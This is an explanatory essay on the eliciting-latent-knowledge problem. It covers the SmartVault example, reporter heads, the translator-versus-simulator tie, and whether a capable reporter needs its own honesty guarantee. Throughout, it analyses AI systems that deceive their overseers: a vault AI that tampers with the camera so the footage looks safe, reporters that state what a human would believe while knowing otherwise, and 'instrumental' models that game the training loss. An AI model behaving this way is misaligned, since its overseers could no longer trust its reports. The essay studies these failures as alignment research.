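# Whether a capable reporter of an AI's knowledge needs its own honesty guarantee

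## Predictors, reporters and the problem of honest answers

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI model to report what it knows, including where humans cannot check the answer. The standard example comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to make AI systems do what their developers intend.

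"Latent" here means hidden from the person asking. A model can know more than its users because it receives more data or because it makes better use of the same data. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a drone that streams its camera and laser-ranging data to a human. The human has the same measurements as the drone but can't interpret the laser points, while the drone's model may use them to judge the size and distance of everything nearby.

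One way to get at such knowledge is to train a second component, a *reporter*, to answer questions from the first model's internal state.

### The SmartVault

The example from 2021 concerns a diamond kept in the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery for stopping thieves. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot operate the machinery well enough to stop a skilled robber, so an AI system does it. The central part of that system is a *predictor*, which takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries them out. Humans rate the forecast footage, another model learns to predict their ratings, and a search procedure looks through many action sequences for the one with the highest predicted rating.

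Many of those sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. A plan that swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera produces the same good footage as a plan that keeps the diamond on its pedestal. The search compares footage, so it can't distinguish these plans, and it may even favour the fake. Christiano (2021) discusses an earlier version of the story in *My research methodology* and points out that a fiction staged for the cameras can look much better than any future the system could really bring about.

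The owner could install more cameras. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but do not want to rely on it. They argue that a sophisticated enough plan may get around any set of sensors, and that an owner who must keep adding sensors to guard against the security system itself is in a bad position. They would rather ask the system what is going on. The predictor can forecast what a hacked camera will show, and it could hardly do so without representing the hack somewhere, so in that sense it "knows" about the tampering.

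*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* gives no formal definition of knowledge. Under its informal test, a predictor knows a fact if some feature of its computation reliably tracks that fact and improves its predictions by doing so. In the SmartVault example, the predictor knows that the diamond is gone if it predicts the camera footage correctly only because something in its computation registers the loss. Some other cases are borderline, but this one is clear.

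### Reading the predictor's state

Researchers can look for this knowledge in the predictor's *activations*, the numbers a neural network computes internally while processing an input. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that a chatbot's activations are the long lists of numbers it turns words into before producing words again. People can't read these numbers directly as statements about diamonds, so the scheme needs a reporter.

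Christiano and colleagues picture the predictor as working in two stages. It first works out what is happening in the vault, then turns the result into video. The reporter is a second output, or "head", which branches off after the first stage. It receives the activations and a question in ordinary language, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", and produces an answer. The questions are about the vault, not about what the AI system is trying to do or whether it is lying, so the right answer is usually clear to anyone who knows what happened.

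Training the reporter requires examples with correct answers, but in the cases that matter most no one can supply them, because the footage would fool the people writing the answers. The obvious first attempt is therefore to train only on easy cases, in which the AI running the vault is weak enough that people can follow its plans. If it tampers with a sensor, it does so clumsily enough for everyone to notice. Humans label these cases with confidence, and the reporter learns to match their labels. The developers then ask it about the hard cases and hope it answers those honestly too.

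This hope has some merit because the predictor already has a model of the scene, and putting that model into words may be the most natural way for a reporter to answer.

### Two reporters with the same score

But at least two very different reporters would do well on the easy cases. To describe them exactly, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a diagram whose nodes stand for facts about the world and whose arrows show which facts depend on which. The two nets can have different nodes. The human's might have a node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack", while the predictor's might have no node for the diamond, only a node for each point in space that records what is there. Real networks are far messier, but there is little reason to trust a training method on them if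 it fails even in this simple case.

A *direct translator* maps what the predictor represents into human terms. To answer a question about the diamond, it searches the predictor's points in space, finds the diamond, and checks which of the human's options covers that location. A *human simulator* takes only the footage and the actions from the predictor, works out what a person would believe after seeing them, and answers with that belief.

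Let *z* be the predictor's internal state and *o(z)* the footage and actions one can read off from it. The direct translator computes some function *T(z)* of the whole state. The human simulator computes *H(o(z))*, where *H* maps observations to the conclusions a human would draw from them. The human simulator therefore gives the same answer for any two states with the same *o(z)*, even if they differ in other ways.

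Christiano and colleagues also write both reporters as short programs for a toy universe, Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die by fixed rules. The predictor tracks every cell. The humans see only how many cells are alive in each large block, and from changes in these counts they infer "objects" that move. If someone asks whether an object is at a certain place, the direct translator adds up the probability of all cell histories with the matching pattern there. The human simulator first reduces each history to block counts and then computes what a human would infer from them.

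In the vault example, the two reporters give different answers when someone hacks the camera. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes two worlds that look identical on screen and lists the answers each reporter would give to the question "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

| What really happens | What the camera shows | Human simulator | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|---|
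| The diamond stays where it is | Diamond on pedestal | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief hacks the camera and takes the diamond | Diamond on pedestal | "Yes" | "No" |

The reporters give different answers only in the second world, which the training set leaves out because a person labelling it from the footage would wrongly write "yes". In the remaining cases, the humans are right about what happened, so *T(z)* and *H(o(z))* always agree and both reporters have the same loss, the error score that training reduces. Gradient descent, which reduces the loss by adjusting a network's parameters step by step, could produce either reporter, and the developers could not tell from the loss which one they had.

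With perfect labels, the human simulator and the direct translator score equally well. If the labellers make mistakes, the human simulator scores higher, because it reproduces each mistake while the direct translator is penalised for answering correctly. Christiano and colleagues regard this as more manageable than the tie. Developers could, for instance, penalise an answer only when a human is confident that it is wrong. And if the direct translator needs only 10,000 examples to train on, an error rate well below one in 10,000 does no harm.

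### Builder and breaker

Christiano and colleagues try to break the tie with a game played on paper. A "builder" proposes a training strategy, and a "breaker" tries to describe a plausible situation in which the strategy produces a reporter that gives a clearly wrong answer although the model knows better. A single counterexample defeats the proposal, even if the situation is unlikely, because they want a method that keeps working however capable models become.

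In one round, the builder suggests that a trusted human run the vault, try to fool the other humans, and then label the footage truthfully. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person might think of, and the operator exploits number 9. An observer who thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 notices nothing wrong, so a reporter that imitates the observer answers incorrectly, and the direct translator gains an advantage.

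The breaker replies with a better imitator, a reporter that still reasons as a human would but thoroughly enough to check all hundred weaknesses and catch everything the operator can devise. It fails only later, when the AI system corrupts the computer's memory by exploiting a fact about transistors that no human knows. Giving the humans AI assistants to improve their understanding lets them label more tricks correctly, but the breaker can then propose a reporter that imitates these better-informed people.

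Better training data alone did not solve the builder's problem, so Christiano and colleagues turned to strategies that favour one reporter over another because of how it computes its answers, such as penalties on size and computing time. ARC then held a contest for outsiders in early 2022. It received 197 proposals and grouped about 90% of them into families according to the counterexamples they face. Proposals in one family would reward a reporter whose answers vary with the predictor's state, since the direct translator distinguishes the two worlds in the table and the human simulator does not. But a reporter can use the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick any story that fits the footage, so that its answers vary a great deal but reveal nothing about the diamond.

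A counterexample of this kind shows that a strategy can fail, but not how often it would fail with real models. Christiano and colleagues allow that training on easy questions may work perfectly well in practice.

Friedl and colleagues have since turned the tie into a theorem. They separate two properties that are easy to run together. An answer is *truthful* if it matches the facts, and *honest* if it gives the value that the agent itself considers most probable. Formally, the answer *y* to a question about a variable *Y* is honest when

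Pr(*Y* = *y* | what the agent observes) ≥ Pr(*Y* = *y′* | what the agent observes)

for every alternative *y′*, with the probabilities taken from the agent's own model of the world. Now suppose that an evaluator rewards the answers it believes correct, that it makes no mistakes during training, and that it would make some in a situation outside the training set. If the training strategy has no preference among agents that perform optimally in training, it may produce an "evaluation simulator", which is the human simulator extended to any kind of grader. If the evaluator does make mistakes in training, and they follow a pattern that the agent can learn, the result is harsher, and every agent that performs optimally is an evaluation simulator.

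The theorem for a faultless evaluator shows that a risk exists but doesn't quantify it. The theorem covers only strategies that judge an agent by its behaviour, so it would not apply to a strategy that had an independent reason to prefer the direct translator. Researchers are still looking for ways to train models beyond the limits of their graders. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) uses the same contrast between translator and simulator, and proposes exposing a language model to oversight of varying quality during training, in the hope of drawing on the model's idea of an ideal evaluator once the model is in use.

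Friedl and colleagues define honesty for a single agent answering from its own beliefs. In the SmartVault, the beliefs of interest are in the predictor, but the answers come from the reporter. Anthropic has trained copies of its Claude model to do something like the reporter's job by describing Claude's activations in plain English, and it warns that the descriptions can be wrong. If a description includes an invented detail of the text Claude was reading, a researcher can check it against the text, but a false claim about Claude's internal reasoning is harder to catch.

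The SmartVault's reporter is also a trained model, and it was scored on questions that people could already answer. Why should anyone believe its answers to other questions? If a second reporter checked the first, would the second need checking too?

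## A reporter that draws its own conclusions

The owner of the SmartVault may ask about something the predictor has the evidence to work out but never has. A useful reporter would finish the reasoning itself, and the owner would then depend on the reporter's judgement as well as the predictor's.

People hold beliefs in this unfinished form too. The philosopher Boghossian points out that many beliefs stay in the background until they are needed, and that some philosophers divide these into explicit and implicit ones. An explicit belief comes from a judgement the person once made. Nearly everyone believes implicitly that no giraffe has ever been mayor of Paris. Most have never made that judgement, and if asked, they work it out on the spot from what they know about giraffes and mayors.

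The predictor produces video, so it doesn't need to work out answers that the video doesn't depend on. *Reporter-side inference* is reasoning by the reporter that reaches a conclusion the predictor had not computed. It is the basis of an argument that a capable reporter needs its own *honesty guarantee*, which is a reason to believe its answers where humans can't check them. That reason could come from a proof, a training method or a test.

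### The argument for a regress

The argument has four premises.

1. Some of what the predictor knows is only implicit, so a reporter has to infer it.
2. The conclusion of that inference rests partly on the reporter's own knowledge.
3. A reporter with knowledge of its own could know better than it says.
4. Getting honest answers from a model that could know better than it says is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

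If all four premises hold, developers who build a reporter to solve ELK for the predictor must then solve ELK for the reporter. They could train a second reporter to read the first one's activations. But the second would have to be capable enough to follow the first one's reasoning, and the same premises would apply to it. The result would be a regress in which each reporter needs another to verify its honesty.

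A blunter objection, which does not involve inference, comes from *elk shaving*, a forum post that dismisses the ELK report as a rabbit hole. The post asks how trusting the reporter's answer differs from trusting the AI not to deceive anyone. One reply is that a direct translator only puts the predictor's state into human terms, so if developers had good reason to believe they had trained one, it would have no views of its own to withhold. Premises 1 and 2 are meant to block that reply, because under them the reporter has something to be dishonest about.

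The proposed remedies address different parts of the argument. The activation oracle in the table below is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations in plain language.

| Remedy | Premise it denies | Reason offered |
|---|---|---|
| Use the same learned parameters for predictor and reporter | 2 | The reporter has no separate knowledge to draw on |
| Train a model to report on itself | 2 | The model that answers is the model whose knowledge is in question |
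| Cap the reporter's size or computing time | 3 | The reporter is too weak to know much better than it says |
| Train a separate copy as an activation oracle | 3 | Training and tests may show that it says what it concludes |
| Have a chain of overseers check one another | None | Each check may be easier than the last, so the sequence can end |

A cap also has a cost that premise 1 makes plain: a reporter too weak to infer much will leave implicit knowledge unreported.

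### Whose belief is it?

Suppose the predictor represents that the vault door's lock opened at 3:12 a.m. without a key code and that the door now hangs slightly out of line. It uses both facts to forecast the footage, since a crooked door casts a different shadow. It has never computed whether someone forced the door because, given these facts, the answer makes no difference to the video.

The owner asks whether someone forced the door. The reporter reads the two facts and adds two numbers of its own. From what it knows about vaults, it puts the probability of a forced door at 2% before looking at the evidence. It also judges that the two facts together are 50 times as likely if someone forced the door as if nobody did. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, says to multiply the prior odds by this ratio:

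(0.02 / 0.98) × 50 = 50/49 ≈ 1.02

Odds of 50 to 49 are a probability of 50/99, so the reporter answers "about 50%".

The 50% is best described as the reporter's belief, based on the predictor's evidence. The predictor supplied both facts but neither number. If the reporter had started from 1%, it would have answered 34%, and from 10% it would have answered 85%, with the predictor's state unchanged. The predictor might not have reached 50% itself if it had carried on reasoning, because it might have started from a different prior. If its background knowledge implied a prior of 0.1%, the same ratio would have taken it to about 5%.

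A one-word answer hides even more of the reporter's contribution. The definition of honesty from Friedl and colleagues requires only the most probable value, so the reporter's honest answer is "yes" by half a percentage point at a prior of 2%, but would be "no" at 1.9%. They allow that a question can also be read as a request for a probability, in which case the definition would have to change.

Christiano and colleagues give an example of an answer that combines the predictor's beliefs with a human's. Suppose that some plans repeatedly access one location in the computer's memory, which looks innocent but helps to corrupt the camera. Given such a plan, the predictor assigns a 49% probability to tampering, while a human who doesn't see why the memory access matters assigns 1%. The predictor also assigns a 50% probability to the diamond looking safe. A human who saw a safe-looking diamond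 after such a plan would think tampering and a successful defence equally likely. The human simulator multiplies the predictor's 50% by the human's 50% and reports a 25% chance of tampering, which matches neither the predictor's estimate nor the human's.

Christiano and colleagues hoped to catch this mixture by the pattern it produces. The human simulator gives tampering and a safe diamond a 25% chance each, but only a 0.5% chance of both. If the two were independent, the chance of both would be about 6%. Trainers could penalise answers that exclude one another so strongly. But the researchers sketch how a bad reporter could look for such patterns and adjust its answers to hide them, so the check may fail against a capable reporter.

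At the other extreme is a reporter that does nothing but infer. Demski (2022), in *ELK Thought Dump*, considers taking a human's probability distribution, conditioning it on the complete record of the predictor's computation, and reporting the result:

answer to *X* = P_human(*X* | record of the predictor's computation)

Every answer would then be a human's belief, with the predictor's state as evidence. Demski argues that nobody could rationally prefer another reporter to this one, because any good reason for trusting the other would already have influenced the human's conclusion. The scheme requires ideal reasoning with the human's model, which no one can carry out. Demski also admits the scheme is a bit absurd, since people who knew how to extract knowledge from the predictor would just do so.

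### Looking up, translating and inferring

The door example seems to separate lookup, translation and inference. If one number in the predictor's state records whether the door is open, the reporter can look it up. If the predictor records only what is at each point in space, the reporter has to translate by combining many of these records to establish whether the door is open. The reporter has to infer whether someone forced the door.

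The boundary between translating and inferring is hard to draw, because translation can take a lot of computation. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor that thinks in terms of low-level physics. To say how many people are in the room, a translator might have to work up from fields to atoms to molecules to solid bodies. If the predictor's Bayes net has 10¹³ nodes, almost any question could involve a large number of them. Christiano and colleagues have no precise account of what a translator should compute in general. Informally, they picture translation as combining two correspondences, one from the predictor's model to reality and another from reality to the human's model.

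In their toy universe, the Game of Life, the translator's work depends on what the predictor stores. In their code, the predictor's state contains whole histories of the grid, so the translator checks the right moment for the right pattern. In their prose, the translator simulates starting positions forwards. Both versions give the same answer. But if the predictor stores only starting positions, the translator has to do work that the predictor may never have done, which looks like inference even though the translator adds no opinion of its own.

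Some translations also require a decision about what a word should mean. Christiano and colleagues describe an AI system that knows about viruses and a human who blames the flu on miasma, or bad air. If ten people fall ill after a party, they want the system to say that miasma was present, because the pattern that the human explains by miasma has a real cause. If a poisoner went through the guest list instead, the system should say that there was no miasma. The predictor has no stored fact about miasma in either case. Christiano and colleagues treat this as a borderline case that wouldn't count against a proposed solution to ELK.

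Looking things up isn't entirely safe either. A predictor that protects a vault may keep track of what a guard and a thief each believe, so a stored statement that the door is locked might be the guard's belief rather than the predictor's. If the guard was right throughout training, a reporter could learn to report the guard's beliefs as the predictor's own, and it would then be wrong when someone fooled the guard.

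Demski has similar trouble saying how much a reporter should reason. If the predictor knows that someone has pushed the first domino in a row, a perfect reasoner could tell the owner how every other domino will fall. But ELK is meant to elicit only what the predictor knows, and Demski sees no clear way to specify a translator that reasons well enough to translate but draws no further conclusions. The interpreter also relies on its own beliefs earlier than premise 2 suggests. In Demski's example, Alice has no direct access to reality, so she can judge whether Bob's beliefs are true only by comparing them with her own.

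One could replace the sharp line with a measure of how hard an answer is to extract. The predictor's state would then contain knowledge of a fact if a program of length *K*, running for time *T*, could read the fact from the record of the predictor's computation, with *K* + log *T* below some chosen limit. A sorting algorithm printed in a manual would count as knowledge unless the manual was encrypted with an unbroken cipher. This definition rules out far-fetched inferences, but it can't determine whether a belief comes from the predictor or the reporter. The reporter's 2% prior takes only a few bits to write down, so a short, fast program could include it, and the 50% figure would count as the predictor's knowledge.

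Developers might instead test whether an answer changes when the predictor's state changes. The reporter's answer about the door passes this test because it depends on the two facts. The Alignment Research Center describes reporters that use the state only as a source of random numbers, and their answers pass too.

None of this refutes premise 2. The argument needs only some clear cases of inference, and the door is one. Premise 1 is easier to challenge because it requires the predictor to *know* what the reporter infers, and in the door example it's natural to reply that the predictor never knew whether anyone had forced the door. Someone who gives this reply can limit reporters to translation, but will then miss things the owner wants to know. *Is ELK enough?* describes cases in which a plan contains all the information needed to locate the diamond, but with some reasonable predictor designs,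 even a direct translator would say that the diamond is in the vault, regardless of where it really was.

### The careful reader and the bluffing student

A critic of the ELK scheme has called the reporter's task *creative interpretation*, meaning working out what a text or a network implies from what it makes explicit. To follow a film, for example, the audience usually has to infer from context whether a few hours or a few weeks have passed between two scenes.

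A reporter may face a similar task. The predictor probably won't represent everything it knows in a form that can be read directly. Some of its beliefs may depend on how it uses its explicit representations, on patterns across them, or on what is missing from them. Others may have no explicit representation behind them, so the reporter would have to infer them from beliefs that are easier to find. A reporter that did not interpret would leave all of these out.

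The worry is that a reporter will interpret too much. Even a careful reader of a novel has to infer what the author left unsaid, but a reporter might also guess at what it could have read. It might decode only the few parts of the predictor's state that are easy to read and guess the rest from context, like a student who writes a book report after skipping several chapters.

The reader and the student both reason from evidence to a plausible conclusion. If the plot is predictable, they will often agree, so it is hard to tell them apart by their scores. Suppose the predictor also represents a locksmith's visit that morning, in a part of the network that the reporter never learned to read. The reporter would still answer "about 50%", and its reasoning would look just as good as before. But it would now be bluffing, because the predictor's state contains a fact that would have changed the answer.

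A teacher can open a novel and check whether anything in it supports a student's interpretation. No one can yet read a large network this way, and it isn't obvious what would distinguish good interpretation from bad when people don't understand the system of representation. This problem would remain even if developers had ruled out the human simulator, because a bluffing reporter may be sincerely trying to say what the predictor thinks.

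### Misplaced credit and deliberate falsehood

A book report makes claims about the plot and implies that they come from the book. Similarly, a reporter's answer gives a probability that someone forced the door and, if people use the reporter to read the predictor, also makes a claim about what the predictor believes. Either claim can be wrong, and the regress argument tends to conflate these two failures.

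An honest reporter can give its own best estimate about the door, which it or its users then mistake for the predictor's. The answer is still honest by Friedl and colleagues' definition, since the reporter believes it. The harm depends on why the owner asked. The source of the 50% hardly matters if the owner is deciding whether to call the police. But if the owner wants to know whether the vault's AI system allowed for a break-in when it chose its plan, the answer is misleading, because the system did not.

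An honest reporter can also be wrong. Friedl and colleagues describe a football referee who believes that his linesmen have taken bribes. When they correctly report that a goal was onside, he doesn't believe them and disallows it, which is an honest mistake. A reporter with a bad prior can make the same kind of mistake, and the remedy is to examine its reasoning. Because it is honest, it can list the two facts it read and the two numbers it added itself, and the owner can compare the 2% with burglary records.

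The other failure is a reporter that says what it knows to be false. Suppose the evidence about the door is much stronger, with a likelihood ratio of 5,000 instead of 50. The reporter then becomes 99% confident that the answer is yes, but it says "no", perhaps because training taught it to say what a person watching the footage would believe. Asking it to explain its reasoning wouldn't help, because the explanation would come from the same reporter. Its scores on checkable questions wouldn't help either, because an honest reporter would have scored the same. Developers would have to extract a conclusion that the reporter has reached but doesn't state, which is the SmartVault problem again with the reporter in the predictor's place.

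Only this failure raises the full ELK problem again for the reporter. The original door example shows that a reporter can add knowledge, but it gives no evidence that the reporter would withhold any. Premise 3 is only that the reporter *could* know better than it says. That possibility is enough to matter to developers who want a worst-case guarantee, but those deciding how much to trust a particular reporter also need to know how likely the failure is. Experiments on readers that answer from their own knowledge are relevant to that likelihood.

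If the reporter is honest, it arguably doesn't matter whether it gives its own belief or the predictor's. Demski argues that people can trust a reporter's statements if, and only if, they correlate highly with the facts, both during training and after it. Friedl and colleagues prove a related result, that in suitable environments a capable enough agent's honest answers are exactly the true ones if its observations are enough to identify the right answer. An owner who wants to know about the vault would then benefit from a reporter that knows more than the predictor.

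### What the ELK report asks for

The formal problem statement in the ELK report doesn't mention a separate reporter. It starts with a model *M* that gradient descent would train for some task, such as forecasting footage, by reducing a loss ℒ. Developers must supply a modified model *M*⁺ that does the same task and can then answer a question in natural language. Training *M*⁺ may take only about as much computation as training *M*. *M*⁺ must also run in similar time to *M* and have a similar loss when it isn't asked a question. When it is asked one, it must not give an answer *A* that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than another answer *A′*.

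The reporter is part of *M*⁺, so the last condition covers what the reporter knows. Suppose developers announce a solution for the predictor, and it then turns out that the reporter had concluded 99% and answered "no". According to the regress argument, they have solved one problem and now face another, but under the problem statement they haven't solved the original one, because the combined model gave an answer that it knew was worse. If they add another reporter to check this one, it also becomes part of the model and the condition applies to the enlarged model, so there is no regress in the definition, at least.

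In place of a formal definition of "knows", Christiano and colleagues list features that together strongly suggest that a model knew *A′* was better:

- The question is unambiguously about something in the real world, *Z*.
- *A* and *A′* are very different answers. If they are estimates, the gap is large compared with the uncertainty.
- *Z* has observable effects that the human roughly understands.
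- The model understands how the human uses the relevant words, and would answer correctly where the human could judge *Z* correctly, if doing so lowered its loss.
- *Z* matters to the task, so that the best output would be different if *Z* were different.
- Some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks *Z*, and the model achieves a lower loss because of it.
- In the case at hand, this feature gives the model a much lower loss in the real world, where *A′* is right, than it would have if *A* were the better answer.

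The original door example doesn't meet this standard. At 50%, neither "yes" nor "no" is clearly worse. At 99%, one answer is clearly worse, but the last three features are still missing if ℒ measures only how well the model forecasts footage, because whether the door was forced made no difference to the video. The reporter's conclusion could qualify if we counted the loss from its own training on questions. Christiano and colleagues say that the features aren't necessary conditions for knowledge, so their absence doesn't rule the case out. But the list fits a predictor better than a reporter that has learned things useful only for answering questions.

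The problem statement removes the regress from the definition but gives developers no method for meeting its last condition. They can't see directly what *M*⁺ knows, and the tie between translator and simulator remains. A more capable reporter also makes the condition harder to meet, because it has more knowledge that its answers must not contradict. The limits on computation help somewhat, since they leave the reporter little room for lengthy reasoning of its own.

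Friedl and colleagues also treat the whole system as a single agent with one world model. They note that one agent might know more than another because it is better at mathematics or logic, or has more computing power, but they assume that every agent makes the best possible use of its world model. This assumption sets aside the gap between what an agent represents and what it has worked out, because such an agent has already drawn every conclusion its model supports. Premise 1 therefore never applies to it, so their impossibility theorem doesn't depend on implicit knowledge and applies even to a perfect reasoner.

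Christiano and colleagues expect learned reasoning to need no special technique. If a predictor makes deductions in formal logic, each deduction works much like an update in a Bayes net, and a direct translator would have to learn what the predictor's logical sentences mean. They expect this to remain true when the predictor uses learned rules of thumb to choose its next deduction, although they would want to check once they could handle simpler cases. If what they say about the predictor also holds for a reporter, a method that worked on the predictor should work on the reporter too, and each further step of the regress would repeat a solved problem instead of posing a harder one. However, no one has yet found a method that is sure to work on the predictor.

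A footnote in the ELK report comes closer to the regress argument. Instead of searching through plans by brute force, a realistic SmartVault might learn a policy, which proposes actions, or a value function, which estimates how promising a situation is. Christiano and colleagues write that in practice they would care about ELK for each of these learned models. They are discussing only parts of the search, but a reporter is also a learned model, and it too can contain knowledge that its outputs leave out.

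They are more concerned about models that learn new models inside themselves. The reporter in the door example does something simpler, only multiplying the prior odds by a ratio. But both numbers came from its training, and no one has checked them.

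## A reporter that shares the predictor's weights

The two numbers that the reporter added in the door example caused trouble because the predictor had never learned them. Developers could address this by building the predictor and the reporter from the same learned parameters, or weights. In a *two-headed model*, the two share one large body of computation, the trunk, and each has only a small head of its own.

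*A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (Christiano, 2021) describes what developers would want from such a model. Christiano imagines training one AI system to do a job, such as making money for its owner, and to answer questions about the world. If the system buys a stock because it expects a merger, the owner wants to hear about the merger. If it expects the merger because executives have been in talks for a month, the owner wants to hear about the talks too. The system should answer questions using all the knowledge it uses to do the job.

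Sharing weights appears to end the regress by denying premise 2, that a reporter's conclusions rest partly on its own knowledge. Suppose the trunk's knowledge of vaults implies a prior of 0.1% for a forced door. The answering head has no other prior, so it answers "about 5%", as the predictor would have if it had kept reasoning. The owner no longer has to ask whether this belief is the predictor's or the reporter's. A second reporter would have no separate knowledge to report on, since everything the first one knows is already in the predictor.

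Sharing the predictor's weights settles where an answer comes from, but not whether it is honest. A head with access to the whole trunk could still report much less accurately than its knowledge allows, just as a witness can lie about what they remember. That possibility is enough for premise 3. The impossibility theorem from Friedl and colleagues already covers this case because it concerns a single agent.

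Some evidence from real language models also suggests that a network can contain knowledge that does not reach its answers. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* cites experiments in which researchers recovered information about truth from a model's activations without using labels, and concludes that relevant knowledge is often present before the model's outputs reliably express it.

### Two ways to finish the same computation

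*Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (Hubinger, 2021), which grew out of work with Christiano, presents the problem as a short program. The program takes an input *x*, such as a recording from the vault, and a question *q*.

1. A world model turns *x* into a set of basic statements about what is happening.
2. A deduction procedure derives further statements from them.
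3. The answering head takes *q* and the deduced statements and produces an answer.

The *intended model* and the *instrumental model* differ only in step 3. The intended model translates *q* into the system's internal language, finds the answer among the deduced statements, and translates it back into English. The instrumental model looks for a statement of the form "a human asked *q* about *x* would answer *A*" and outputs *A*. It can match *q* as a string of characters without interpreting it.

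In the hacked camera example, the system correctly deduces both "the diamond is in the thief's bag" and "a human asked this question would answer yes". The intended model bases its answer on the first statement, while the instrumental model uses the second.

The instrumental model gives the answers a human simulator would give, but more efficiently. The human simulator in the ELK report has its own description of how people reason, while the instrumental model reuses the one in the trunk, which has to predict people anyway if guards and thieves affect the footage. Christiano uses "instrumental" for any policy that games the loss function in this way, answering well only as a means to a low loss.

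Researchers disagree about which model would result from training. After seven years of talking with machine-learning researchers, Christiano had the impression that many of the optimists expected capable models to learn the intended policy. He thought many alignment researchers were very sceptical. He himself looked for the simplest case in which a capable model would not learn that policy.

### The cost of each description

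The case for expecting the instrumental model rests on simplicity. Theorists often represent gradient descent's preference for simple models with a simplicity prior, which halves a model's probability for every extra bit in its description. *Understanding the two-head strategy for teaching ML to answer questions honestly* (Scherlis, 2022) replaces gradient descent with repeated random draws from such a prior, keeping only models that fit the training data. Scherlis admits the comparison is imperfect.

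The following figures are invented for illustration. Let the trunk take 1,000,000 bits to describe, of which 20,000 describe how people think and talk. The answering head then adds one of these costs:

| | Honest translation | Copying human answers |
|---|---|---|
| The head needs its own human model | 9,000 bits | 20,500 bits |
| The head can reuse the trunk's human model | 9,000 bits | 500 bits |

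The honest head needs 9,000 bits in both cases because it has to specify how English words relate to the trunk's internal statements. The copying head needs 500 bits to find the predicted human answer, plus 20,000 for a human model if it can't reuse one. Without reuse, the honest head is 11,500 bits shorter. Sharing weights removes the second knower, but in this example it also allows reuse, which makes the copying head 8,500 bits shorter than the honest one, so the prior favours copying by a factor of 2⁸⁵⁰⁰.

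The honest head might also reuse the human model, since a description of people includes how they use language. Hubinger thinks this could plausibly recover all the extra bits, but he gives two ways it might not. The trunk might represent people neuron by neuron, with nothing about language that a head could easily read off. Or it might represent how people turn thoughts into words, including their mistakes and biases, and a head that copied this procedure would copy those too.

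### Making honesty pay for itself

The intended model describes human language twice, in its answering head and in the trunk's model of people. In 2021 Christiano proposed using the head's description to shorten the trunk's, so that the length saved in the trunk would make up for the length that honest answering adds.

In this scheme the model has two answering heads, one honest and one that copies human answers. One group of parameters specifies both heads and a trunk that lacks a model of humans. A second group supplies the human model, which must make the two heads agree on a set of questions that people can answer correctly. Most candidate human models fail this test because they describe people who use words wrongly. Few candidates remain, so specifying one takes fewer bits.

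Scherlis gives a general formula for the effect. If *a* stands for the parameters of the heads and the incomplete trunk, *b* for the human model, and *G* for the condition, the adjusted prior is

*p*_G(*a*, *b*) = *p*(*a*, *b*) / *p*(*G* | *a*)

The saving in bits is −log₂ *p*(*G* | *a*), so it is large when a random *b* would rarely satisfy the condition. A reader of the post compared this to a door with a complicated lock. Only a particular key opens it, so seeing it open tells you a lot about the key, whereas almost anyone can open a door that only needs a push.

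With the invented figures, the incomplete trunk takes 980,000 bits, the honest head 9,000, the copying head 500 and the human model 20,000, or 1,009,500 in total. If only one in 2⁹⁰⁰⁰ candidate human models makes the heads agree, the condition saves 9,000 bits:

1,009,500 − 9,000 = 1,000,500

That is exactly the complexity of the plain instrumental model, which has a full trunk and a copying head. The instrumental model's complexity is not reduced in the same way, because two copying heads would agree whatever the human model was like.

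Even if everything works, the proposal only produces a tie. Christiano suggested breaking the tie by adding questions on which a more careful labelling process catches mistakes in ordinary human answers. A head that copies the ordinary answers would get these questions wrong.

Hubinger looked for bad models that could exploit the same reduction in bits and found several. The basic weakness is that a model can impose any condition on its second group of parameters by adding only the bits needed to write the condition down. An instrumental model might require its trunk to predict the second half of every training recording from the first half. Suppose this condition takes 300 bits to write and saves 400,000, since very few world models predict so well. The instrumental model then takes 600,800 bits to specify.

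The honest model can adopt the same condition, but the two savings overlap. A trunk that predicts recordings of people talking must already describe their language well, so the agreement test rules out little more. If the test now saves 1,000 bits instead of 9,000, the honest model needs 608,800 bits, 8,000 more than its competitor. Hubinger considers this probably the most fatal attack on the original proposal.

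He tried to fix it by testing agreement on all possible inputs instead of the training data, so that the condition would leak nothing about the data. But people would get many possible questions wrong, and an honest head should disagree with them on those. The revised condition therefore requires agreement only where the human in the model can understand the question.

This exemption opens a worse loophole, which Hubinger calls "rocks for brains". A human model that understands nothing satisfies the condition automatically, because the heads never have to agree. Such a model is also very short, so a simplicity prior makes the condition easy to satisfy, and the discount disappears. In a related attack, the human model describes people who never let some complicated situation arise. For instance, they might never choose to live for a million years, so the model doesn't have to include what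 they would do if they lived that long.

Hubinger regards the "rocks for brains" problem as basically fatal to the revised version. He suggests fixing this by requiring agreement only on "basic" facts, defined without any human model. He doesn't think such a definition would be especially hard to find, but he doesn't supply one. There is also a technical obstacle, because the savings depend on how training divides the description between the two groups of parameters, and some measures of simplicity favour spreading it evenly. Christiano didn't think he had avoided the instrumental policy either, but he remained reasonably optimistic that some approach could deal with the reuse of human models and with errors in the training data.

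### Why the ELK report plays down sharing

Later in 2021, the ELK report moved its discussion of the reporter reusing the predictor's human model to an appendix. Christiano and colleagues think such reuse is almost inevitable if developers train the predictor and reporter together. They don't treat it as the central difficulty, because without reuse the reporter could still simulate humans on its own.

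The invented figures can show this too. Without reuse, honest translation took 9,000 bits and copying took 20,500, but the number of bits translation takes depends on how far the trunk's concepts are from human ones. If it rises to 60,000, copying is shorter even without reuse.

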